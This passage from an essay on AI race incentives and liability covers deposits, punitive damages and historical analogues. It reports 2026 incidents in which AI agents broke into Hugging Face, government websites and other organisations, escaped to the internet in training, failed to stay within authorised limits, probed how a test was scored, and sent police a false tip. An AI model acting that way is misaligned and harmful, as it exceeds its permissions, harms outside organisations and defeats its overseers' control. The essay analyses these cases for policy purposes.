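Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result when they divide a fixed pool of resources among more companies. They also find a critical number of competitors, below which companies expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence. When there are more competitors than that, companies race even though they expect it to leave them worse off, much like the players in Tan's suicide region. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit companies whether they took part or not, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

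Limiting the companies' resources doesn't always help. Giving every company more computing power always brings the breakthrough sooner. When there are few competitors, it can also make the outcome safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but above the critical number of competitors it makes the outcome more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore think consolidation, which would benefit the largest companies, could sometimes help.

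### The appeals of 2026

People inside the industry have begun to ask for restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and the heads of several rival companies backed him.

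These appeals fit the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where all companies would do better by pacing but none can achieve this alone. The signatories' request for tools also makes sense there, since a company that can't check on its rivals has little reason to trust their promises.

Self-interest could lead a company to support such a rule even if its managers cared nothing for the public. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that companies may favour regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This makes their public calls for regulation weaker evidence of conscience but also more believable, since a company that expects to gain from a rule has a reason to mean what it says.

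Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The models don't rule this out, since a rule that kept newcomers out would reduce both the danger and the competition. But the details of a rule can help to show whether the leading companies that support it want to avoid the danger or the competition. A limit on how fast the most capable systems may advance burdens the leading companies most, whereas an expensive licence burdens newcomers most, so leaders who asked only for the licence would deserve more suspicion.

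Competition law may also be an obstacle. Gan points out that American law treats agreements on research and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an agreement between companies on how fast to develop AI would be exempt from competition law.

On 29 September 2026, the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of protection:

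- internal controls that monitor what the companies' models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties or limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model. The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety. If every company raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The companies would offset part of the gain by devoting more to capability as well. If they also developed AI at a common speed, the probability would be 4 per cent.

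Gan's model leaves out another way auditors might help. If they told each company how capable its rivals' unreleased systems were, they would shorten the delay that makes secret racing attractive. But the accord does not require the companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn little.

None of the six signatories is Chinese. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the two governments. Katzke and Futerman argue that both countries would be safer with such an agreement, because the assumptions that make a country want to win the race also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a country that feared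 losing might attack before its rival was ready. An American limit on speed would not reassure either government about this, and American companies could still fear losing their lead to Chinese developers that the limit did not bind.

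## How harm returns through money, law and reputation, and how it is passed on

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, but the prospect of losing it can still slow them down. A real company can also lose money over accidents far smaller than a catastrophe. Beck described this indirect return of harm mainly as a loss of property and legitimacy. AI companies experienced some of this in 2026, after their own systems entered other organisations' computers without permission.

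Only the company at fault bears the loss from a lawsuit or a lost customer, so that loss does not cancel out as Tan's shared catastrophe does. A modest private loss could therefore restrain a developer more than an enormous shared one, if the private loss is likely enough and the company can't pass it on.

### The incidents of 2026

All of these incidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu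 Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026).

In a third case, which came to light more slowly, an unreleased OpenAI model entered several Australian government websites and saw unpublished statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), this happened on 18 June and OpenAI learnt of it in August. It told the government on 10 September, by writing to a publicly listed email address. OpenAI said the model had not seen any personal health records.

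OpenAI found the Australian breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to review its agents' activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI suffered no consequences from Australia in the twelve weeks between the Medicare breach and the email. This kind of harm affects the company that caused it only after someone notices, and that company may be the first to know.

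### How long the companies held back

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing some of its trial-and-error training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

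In September another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet during training, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI strengthened its defences during the pause and had its own agents attack them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training on 1 October.

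OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the repairs.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision probably lost OpenAI some sales, whereas its short training pauses mainly delayed its work.

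Anthropic announced the longest delay to training on 30 November. It had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building one, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wrote that the delay was a precaution and not a response to any incident. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, and that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work.

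| Restraint | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in some trial-and-error training | Two weeks in summer | Over |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Over |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training | Several weeks in summer | Apparently over |
| OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unclear |
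| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks | In force until January or later |

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the gap is three months, Anthropic is giving up nearly half of it. But in Gan's illustrative model, the common rule that would be best for the companies adds 51 months to the most dangerous period of development, and six weeks is about 3 per cent of that.

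### Inquiries and lost trust

The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it.

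In mid-October the FTC sent both companies subpoenas, as the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each is more than 50 pages long and requests records of safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also intends to make senior executives testify under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that developers should be liable for the harm when agents they direct in security tests hack someone.

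Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* links the subpoenas to a lawsuit that eight American states filed against OpenAI the day before. That suit concerns young users' safety and mental health, so it should not count as a consequence of the break-ins. Engadget also reports that the incidents continued in October, when Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

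Australia has gone furthest towards new rules. Its parliament set up a committee on AI in August, before the public knew about the Medicare breach. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in Sydney and said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of such incidents. Six days later the committee wrote to the prime minister, citing the breach as proof that Australia needed stronger safeguards. The committee wanted independent experts working inside the leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

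On 10 November the government announced that it would introduce mandatory safety standards and a regulator to enforce them, whereas the White House Accord is voluntary. The committee has since finished its work with a report of 46 recommendations. The law firm Piper Alderman stresses in its summary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), that the recommendations do not change the law by themselves.

The costs so far look small for companies of this size. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than 500,000 dollars a day on its review of past incidents. The review will presumably take less than a year, but a full year at that rate would cost about 180 million dollars, less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in 20 billion.

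Investors do not seem to have lost confidence either. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News calls the largest flotation in history. Nobody knows how much it would have raised without the incidents, but they did not stop it from raising money.

Lost public trust is harder to measure. The Straits Times cites a survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The survey took place in August, a month before the government revealed the breaches, so the answers reflect older worries.

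### Whether warning shots deter

A **warning shot** is an accident that alerts people to a larger danger but is small enough to survive. Some researchers hope that a "Chernobyl moment" would persuade AI developers to cooperate. Tan doubts that it would, because of the cancellation effect. An accident may even raise the saviour premium by making a catastrophe look worse, and so speed up the race.

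Tan writes flatly in his abstract that warning shots will fail, but his argument supports only the weaker claim that they won't be decisive unless they change the players' payoffs. He makes an exception for an accident so severe that governments force the leader to pay for unsafe deployment or the winner to share the prize.

The events of 2026 are an imperfect test, because Tan has much worse accidents in mind. His examples are a trading system that sets off a global financial collapse, a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals, and a group that uses AI to make a new pathogen. Nobody has reported a death from the break-ins.

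The record fits the weaker claim fairly well. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days and then resumed. New incidents followed the summer pauses, and no company slowed down on condition that its rivals did the same. The break-ins did not clearly cause the longest delay to training, since Amodei denies that an incident was the reason, but they may have shaped his view of what could go wrong.

In Tan's theory, a company that expects its rivals to race whatever it does should only lose ground by stopping alone. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work, and both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The most likely explanation is that the accidents also threatened each company individually. Customers will hesitate to buy an agent that breaks into other people's systems, and a company that carried on training after a known escape would be in a weak position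 in court. These losses don't cancel out between rivals, so Tan's reasoning allows for them.

The incidents may also have reduced the saviour premium. In the earlier example the premium was 20, because the developer believed his AI had a safety advantage of 20 percentage points. If a break-in by his own agents cut that perceived advantage to 10 points, the premium would fall to 10. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had such break-ins, so neither could easily cite the summer's events as proof that it was the more careful company.

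### Who pays when a company cannot

Larger accidents would bring larger claims, but a company can leave much of the cost to other people. Its shareholders have **limited liability**, so they can lose what they invested but not their houses or savings. The company itself can lose only what it owns. Lawyers call a defendant **judgment-proof** if it can't pay what a court orders.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed defendants who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Such a defendant takes too little care, because any harm beyond his assets costs him nothing extra. He also has less reason to buy insurance, since his premiums would cover losses he could otherwise leave to his victims.

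Suppose an AI company is worth 100 billion euros, and one of its systems has a 1 per cent chance of causing a trillion euros of damage. A precaution costing 200 million euros would lower that chance to 0.9 per cent, saving society a billion euros in expectation. But the company can lose at most 100 billion, so the precaution is worth only 100 million to it, and a selfish board would reject it. If the possible damage were 10 billion, the company could pay for all of it, and its incentive to take precautions would match society's.

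Shavell's problem is worse for poorer companies. A developer with 5 billion euros and little hope of catching up has less to lose in court than the leader and more reason to gamble. Competition can therefore leave the most dangerous decisions to the company that liability deters least.

Insurance could help, because an insurer that covers an AI developer has a reason to inspect it and charge more for recklessness. American nuclear operators similarly monitor one another's safety because they share the costs of an accident. But insurers dislike losses that they can't estimate and that might hit many customers at once. Ordinary policies have long excluded war and nuclear accidents, and in late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company until its money runs out, and then with the victims.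 It also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the company.

Managers can pass on part of their loss by selling stock. Suppose a founder sells a quarter of his 20 billion euros in shares. If an accident later makes the rest worthless, he still has 5 billion, unless a court finds a reason to take it back. The buyers, who may include pension funds, bear the loss though they had no say in the decision. Investors who own a little of everything would also lose on their other shares if the accident damaged the whole economy. This gives them a reason to press for safety, but each has little influence.

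Even the founder's remaining loss might barely trouble him. On Jones's scale with a risk aversion of 2, someone who spends 100 times as much as the average American would lose only 0.03 of 7 possible units of well-being if he cut his spending by three quarters. A financial penalty therefore does little to deter a very rich person who cares only about what money buys. Disgrace or a prison sentence might deter him more, because he can't pass those on to someone else.

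### What a fine can do

The European Union's AI Act (2024) allows the European Commission to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 600 million. The 15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million.

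A fine of 600 million euros is about 11 days' revenue for this company. If breaking a rule let it release a model early and earn an extra billion euros, it would be 400 million better off after paying the maximum fine. If it had only an even chance of being caught, the expected fine would be 300 million, so any gain above that would make the violation profitable on average.

The maximum penalty is also the same whether a violation leads to a million euros of damage or a trillion. California's 2025 law sets a far lower maximum of a million dollars per violation, which a company with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars takes in about every 26 minutes.

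Besides imposing fines, the Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost much more than 600 million euros. Victims can also sue for compensation. But all of these penalties depend on a regulator or a victim finding out. Australia's committee recommended that regulators should not be able to use companies' mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity to punish them, though regulators could still investigate independently. This trade-off makes honest reporting less risky for a company, but it also gives the company less to fear from an accident.

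No court could collect damages after human extinction, so a law making a selfish company liable for everyone's death would not deter it. The same is roughly true of a successful coup, since the courts would then answer to the people who carried it out. For liability to deter these catastrophes, the company has to pay before they happen.

### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's actual loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

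Suppose a company releases an AI system with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe costing 10 trillion euros, an expected loss of 1 billion euros. The flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that ends up in court. If the court orders the company to pay 100 billion euros for the smaller accident, the company's expected payment is also 1 billion euros, so it has the right incentive to fix the flaw. If the smaller accident is ten times as likely, a payment of 10 billion euros is enough.

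Shavell's problem arises again in the first case, because few companies could pay 100 billion euros. Weil's insurance requirement is meant to solve this, but it needs insurers willing to sell such a policy. The proposal works best for dangers that produce many small accidents before a large one. It would fail against an AI that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop, because there would be no near miss to punish.

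Judges and juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Experts disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred or more, so the damages could vary just as widely. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the actual harm would be constitutional. A near miss that did 50 million euros of damage might then bring 450 million in punitive damages, far below the 100 billion in the example. New legislation could remove some of these limits but not the constitutional one.

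A court applying Weil's idea would have to estimate the chance that more capable agents would one day kill people, and the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that would be. OpenAI had plainly failed to contain its agents. But METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, and it is unclear how much the attack should affect the court's estimate.

### A deposit before deployment

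Tan would require a developer to hand over a large sum to an independent custodian before deploying an advanced AI. The developer would get the money back after a safe deployment but lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate from an independent body, even if nothing went wrong.

He calculates that the liability should be 2*D*, twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause each player. It has to equal both players' combined losses because the leader's own loss cancels out. With the earlier numbers, *D* is 100 and the liability is 200. The smallest prize that would tempt a player to deploy first then rises from 1.25 to 51.25, which is also the smallest prize that makes deployment worthwhile for the two players together.

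Tan concedes that nobody could deposit 2*D*, which is twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum can be enough. For a player who expects a prize of 10, leading is worth 7 more than following. If he pays only when his AI fails, and the chance of failure is 20 per cent, a liability of 35 removes that advantage. If he is certain to lose the deposit when he deploys without a certificate, a deposit of 7 is enough.

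In Tan's equation, the leader loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but in his description, the leader loses it for deploying without a certificate. This difference matters more than Tan acknowledges. If an unsafe AI kills everyone, the developer dies too, so the threat of also losing the deposit adds no deterrent. Only the version with the certificate can deter a developer from risking extinction, and it depends on a reliable certifier, because one that approves an unsafe system returns the deposit and removes the deterrent.

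Tan suggests catastrophe bonds as one way to hold the money. Ordinary catastrophe bonds pass the risk from the issuer to outside investors, who put up the capital and lose it if the disaster happens. Tan wants the opposite, so his version works only if the developer supplies the capital.

The deposit would also have to bind every serious competitor. If the United States imposed one and China didn't, a Chinese developer could still go first. Stopping a developer with a large saviour premium would take a larger deposit. In the earlier example, the premium raised the margin in favour of leading from 7 to 27, so the deposit would have to be almost four times as large. Tan expects that a leader might treat losing the deposit as a reasonable price for total dominance.

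### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy therefore makes dominance less attractive by giving the follower a share of the AI's value. If that share were half, deploying first would gain nothing. With the same numbers, a share of about 49 per cent raises the threshold to 51.25, while 44 per cent is enough to restrain the player who expects a prize of 10. A smaller share still helps when combined with a deposit. If the follower receives a quarter, the margin in favour of leading falls from 7 to 3, and so does the deposit needed to remove it.

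Sharing would also help with a danger that inspections create. Tan thinks a leader that knows its rivals are far behind can be careful without losing the race. But near the end of the race, a rival that learns from the inspectors that the leader is about to deploy may rush out its own unsafe system to avoid losing everything. It has much less reason to do this if it will receive a large share anyway.

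One objection is that a generous share could make everyone wait for someone else to take the risk. Tan welcomes a bias towards delay because he considers the benefits lost by waiting finite and recoverable. Lost money can be recovered, but the lives of people who die in the meantime cannot, and Bostrom counts those deaths as the main loss from delay.

It is also doubtful that control, the most important part of the prize, can be divided. A company can send its rival half its profits and still decide alone how its AI behaves. Two governments that each fear domination by the other would want a share of control, which a payment would not give them.

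Collecting the share could be as difficult as collecting damages after extinction. A winner with the overwhelming power Tan expects could refuse to pay, and no court could force it to. Companies could exchange shares before anyone wins, so that the loser would already own part of the winner. This would still depend on a state strong enough to protect property, and competition authorities usually oppose such arrangements because rivals that own part of one another have less reason to compete.

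## How people exposed to their own risks have behaved, in history and in experiments

Making a developer pay for its accidents works only if people take more care when the loss is their own. Bankers are a good test case, because their wealth often depends on the banks they run and historians can check their decisions in the banks' accounts.

### Bankers with their own money at stake

In the 1870s most shareholders in American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, they lost their shares, and the authorities could also take other property worth up to what the shares originally sold for. Bank presidents owned many of the shares, so they could lose their savings and homes if their bank failed.

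From the 1840s, the New England states passed laws that let newly married women keep their own property. If a bank failed, its creditors could not seize the property of the president's wife if the couple had married after the law. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2019), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared bank presidents who had married before these laws with those who had married after, controlling for each man's state, age and age at first marriage.

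The presidents with protected wives took more risks. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to renew bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The effect was stronger when the wife was richer. The other presidents' caution doesn't seem to have held back industry, since it made no difference to whether local manufacturers installed steam engines.

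Double liability can deter shareholders from making bad loans with depositors' money, as an invented example shows. A bank has 5 million dollars from shareholders and 95 million from depositors. A set of risky loans has an 80 per cent chance of earning 2 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing 20 million, an expected loss of 2.4 million. Shareholders who can lose only their 5 million expect to gain 0.6 million, so they make the loans. Under double liability they can lose 10 million, so they expect to lose 0.4 million and refuse.

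The United States had largely abolished double liability by 1933, and the bankers of 2008 held their wealth in ordinary shares and options. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 large American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, more than eight times a year's pay.

Banks whose chief executives had larger dollar stakes in them did worse in the crisis. If these stakes had made the executives careful, those banks should have done better. A stake one standard deviation larger went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares instead, they found no significant link with share returns. The evidence that large stakes did harm is therefore mixed, but there is no sign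 that they helped.

More than three quarters of the chief executives reported no sales of their existing shares during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any of them had hedged against a fall. The executives lost an average of 31.5 million dollars on their shares, though the median loss was 5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the executives took risks they expected to pay off. If so, their large stakes failed to restrain them because they didn't see the danger.

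Others blame the way banks paid their executives, which Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis". Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, examined Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Measured from the peak share price, each bank's long-serving chief executive lost more than 900 million dollars on paper. But executives had been selling shares for years. The table covers the top five executives at each bank from 2000 to 2008, in millions of 2009 dollars.

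| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about 800 | about 600 |
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |

Both executive teams took out much more than they had started with, and neither bank's rules required anyone to repay a bonus. Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse and would have been much richer without it. They argue that the executives could profit from good short-term results even if those results made a later disaster more likely.

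Both studies can be right. The executives' losses were large and unexpected, but they had already cashed out a lot of money. Data on ten executives at two failed banks can't show whether cashing out made anyone more reckless.

Koudijs and colleagues suggest that large shareholdings didn't make banks safer because banks borrow most of their money and shareholders can lose no more than their shares. A bigger holding therefore mainly increases what a manager can gain. The New England marriage laws, by contrast, changed only how much a bank president could lose.

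An AI founder's shares, like those of bankers in 2008, mainly increase what he can gain. Limited liability limits his financial losses, but it doesn't protect his life.

### London's sewage and Parliament's windows

In the 1850s the water closets of well-off London households emptied through the sewers into the Thames, which also supplied some of the city's drinking water. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49 and more than 10,000 in 1853–54. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette then designed sewers to carry the waste away from the city, but officials argued for years over where it should enter the river.

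The summer of 1858 was very hot, and the smell of the Thames became unbearable in the Houses of Parliament, which stand on its bank. Staff soaked the curtains in chloride of lime, and members talked of moving elsewhere. On 15 July Benjamin Disraeli, the finance minister, introduced a bill that allowed the city's Board of Works to borrow three million pounds to build the sewers. It became law on 2 August.

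Cholera had done far more harm than the smell but had not led to a law. In 1858 the smell reached members of Parliament, who had the power to legislate and couldn't ignore it. Most doctors wrongly believed that foul air spread cholera, so members feared that the stench could kill them. Few of them understood that the sewers prevented cholera by keeping human waste out of the drinking water. In 1866 the disease killed several thousand people in the East End, where the new system was not yet working.

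Parliament had moved part of the problem downstream, because Bazalgette's sewers released untreated waste into the Thames several miles below the city. In 1878 the steamer *Princess Alice* sank near the outfalls and about 650 people died, some of them poisoned by the water, according to survivors. The authorities began shipping the solid waste out to sea in 1887, nearly thirty years after Parliament had dealt with the smell at Westminster.

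### The ozone layer and the climate

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve production, and they later agreed to end it. By the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the treaty with the much weaker Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, global CFC emissions had fallen by more than 95 per cent.

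Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of what each seemed likely to do for Americans. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits of 3,575 billion dollars, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of 21 billion. If the United States had cut its ozone-depleting chemicals by the same amount alone, the estimated benefits would still have been 1,373 billion. Protecting the ozone layer was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because the benefits of cutting exceeded the costs whatever other countries did.

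Acting alone, the United States would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The agency expected 50 per cent of the ozone layer to be lost by 2100 if nobody acted, 49 per cent if only the United States did, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty. The Americans had a selfish reason to act first and a much stronger one to get other countries to join. The treaty included trade sanctions and a fund to help poorer countries replace CFCs.

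Ozone loss is an unusually good example of the boomerang effect. Nearly half the CFCs used in the mid-1970s were American, and skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. People in the main producing countries were therefore more exposed than many people who had hardly used the chemicals, so their relative exposure was above 1.

Consumers and the government acted before the manufacturers did, though. A senior executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that there was no concrete evidence of a danger to the ozone layer. Consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and then in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, after the industry had made progress on substitutes that it could sell abroad if other countries also had to give up CFCs.

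Britain's people were also mostly light-skinned, but its government opposed strict limits for years, influenced by Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British producer of CFCs. The company changed its mind when it saw that substitutes could be profitable. Both populations faced the danger, and their exposure differed too little to explain the difference in policy, which the cost to industry explains better.

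Pure selfishness can't explain the American position either. The agency estimated more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and it counted deaths in the distant future at nearly full value. As Sunstein acknowledges, this suggests some concern for Americans not yet born.

Influential analyses suggested that the United States, which stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol, would lose more than it gained from the Kyoto Protocol even if every country complied. The Senate had already opposed such a treaty by 95 votes to 0. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underrated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more the world must do to address it. Fossil fuels ran most of the economy, while only a few companies made CFCs.

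Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers. But DuPont could sell a refrigerant that did the same job without destroying ozone, and no AI company has an equally capable system that everyone accepts as safe.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but the clean-up cost about a billion dollars and nearly bankrupted the owner. Other electricity companies realised that the public and the regulators would blame the whole industry for one company's mistake. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. It sends teams of engineers, many of them from other companies, to inspect each plant.

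The political scientist Joseph Rees described the arrangement in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute graded the plants and showed the grades privately to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to face colleagues whose own businesses he was endangering. In 1987 the government shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute had been criticising the plant's managers for years, and its pressure then helped force out the company's leaders.

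This was an indirect return in Beck's sense, and a single accident was enough to produce lasting cooperation. That counts against Tan's prediction that warning shots will fail, although his argument concerns rivals in a race. Most American electricity companies at the time had local monopolies, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless one.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute with its power to close plants, and it issued many new rules after the accident, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement came from the companies' inspections. The inspections did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

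AI companies depend on one another's conduct in a similar way, as the inquiries of 2026 showed when they spread from one company to others. But the companies also compete for customers, and one might copy a rival's unreleased system if it saw it. An institute of this kind for AI would have to persuade companies to give their competitors access.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon worked out that this was extremely unlikely. In a report finished in 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that, even on pessimistic assumptions, the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. They still recommended further work because the theory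 was complicated and the experimental evidence was incomplete.

Arthur Compton, who directed part of the bomb project, later wrote that accepting slavery under the Nazis would have been better than risking the end of humanity. In Armstrong's terms, he thought a rival's victory was far less bad than a disaster. According to one account, he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later insisted that there had never been any real chance of ignition.

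The Manhattan Project physicists would have died with everyone else if the bomb had ignited the atmosphere, and they checked that danger before going ahead. Their calculations indicated that the test was safe, so we can't tell from this episode whether they would have stopped if the result had been different. They did not consult the public or any outside body. They also continued after Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed their main reason for hurrying, and tested the bomb in July. Joseph Rotblat, the scientist best known for resigning, left on grounds of conscience when it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

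Nuclear physicists could also be badly wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the yield. Fallout reached islanders and a Japanese fishing crew, and trapped the firing team in their bunker.

AI developers cannot make a comparable calculation, because nobody can work out from established theory whether a more capable system will escape control. Each side has to rely on judgement. Some heads of AI companies put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, which is over 30,000 times the limit in the story about Compton. They may be using the number loosely, but none of them has proposed a limit close to his.

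### Games in which everyone can lose

In a **collective-risk game**, every player risks losing everything if the group fails to reach a common target. The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced it in 2008, with climate change in mind. Six students each received 40 euros. In each of ten rounds they could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund, and they saw what the others had given in the previous round. If the fund reached 120 euros, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

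The table compares everyone contributing an equal share of the target, 20 euros each, with no one contributing. It also shows how many of the ten groups in each version succeeded.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each player's result if all give 20 euros | Expected result if nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
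| 10% | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

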